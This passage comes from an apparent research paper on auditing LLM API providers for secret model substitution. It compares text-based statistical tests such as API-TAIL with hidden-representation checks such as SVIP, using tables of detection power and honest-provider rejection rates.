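The test's error rate depends heavily on which configurations are in the set. Some providers apply penalties that reduce repetition in the model's output. When the researchers left these penalties out of the set, the test rejected the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits with short responses. With the penalties included, the type-I error stayed below the researchers' 10% limit for all 26 honest services.

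However, these 26 "plain" services exclude providers that document adding a system prompt. One such provider failed 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. *API-TAIL* therefore handles different sampling settings well but can still fail an honest provider for adding a system prompt, a problem that AgentProv reduces.

The table shows how often the test detected 10% substitution. Short responses had at most 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

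| Specified model | Substitute | Short, 200 requests | Short, 400 requests | Long, 200 requests | Long, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B (outside provider) | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B (developer's platform) | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
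| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The previous version of the same model is the hardest substitute to detect, and the second row shows that more requests don't always help. Long responses from the developer's platform rarely contained anything unusual enough to be counted, and the test caught even 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The power figures may be somewhat too high, because the genuine responses in the mixtures came from a local copy with default settings, not from a real provider.

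An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in service fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

### How much do hidden representations add?

The SVIP rows in this table are calculated from SVIP's measured error rates, assuming independent errors. One rule is to reject at two or more failures out of three, and the other is to reject at 12 or more out of 200.

| Task | Check | Responses needed | Honest providers rejected | Dishonest providers caught |
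|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution on every prompt | SVIP (Llama-2-13B) | 3 | 0.6% | Over 99.8% |
| Substitution on every prompt | RUT | 100 | 2 of 36 | All 630 pairs |
| Substitution on 10% of prompts | SVIP (Llama-3.1-70B) | 200 | 2.5% | Over 99.8% |
| Substitution on 10% of prompts | *API-TAIL* | 200 | At most 6.9% | 0% to 100%, median 99% |

If a provider always runs a different model from the one requested, checking hidden representations mostly reduces the number of prompts needed to detect it. A hundred short requests cost little, so a user who sees only the text output can still get a reliable answer, provided that system prompts and settings match.

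For 10% substitution, SVIP and *API-TAIL* use similar numbers of requests, but on different tasks. SVIP was tested on detecting Llama-2-7B in place of a model ten times its size. The hardest case in *API-TAIL* was an earlier version of the same model with the same number of weights. Nobody has published SVIP's error rates for such a close substitute.

Internal data probably helps most with compressed copies. The text tests mostly miss 8-bit compression, and AgentProv also missed one of two 4-bit copies. Activation-DiFR, which replays the text, detected 4-bit copies using two to four tokens.

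SVIP's figures also assume that honest responses fail at a single, known rate. The text tests rejected honest providers because they relied on the same kind of narrow null hypothesis. *API-TAIL* tested real services with unknown settings, while Sun and colleagues measured honest responses under their own conditions. A default system prompt also changes hidden representations, and nobody has measured how many honest responses would fail with one in place.

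The earlier results for short factual questions show how much this could matter. An honest provider answering those questions passed about as rarely as a provider that substitutes another model in 10% of ordinary conversations. If the null hypothesis has to allow for pass rates that low, no number of prompts will reveal the substitution. Users know what they asked, so they can correct for the subject, but they usually don't know the provider's system prompt.
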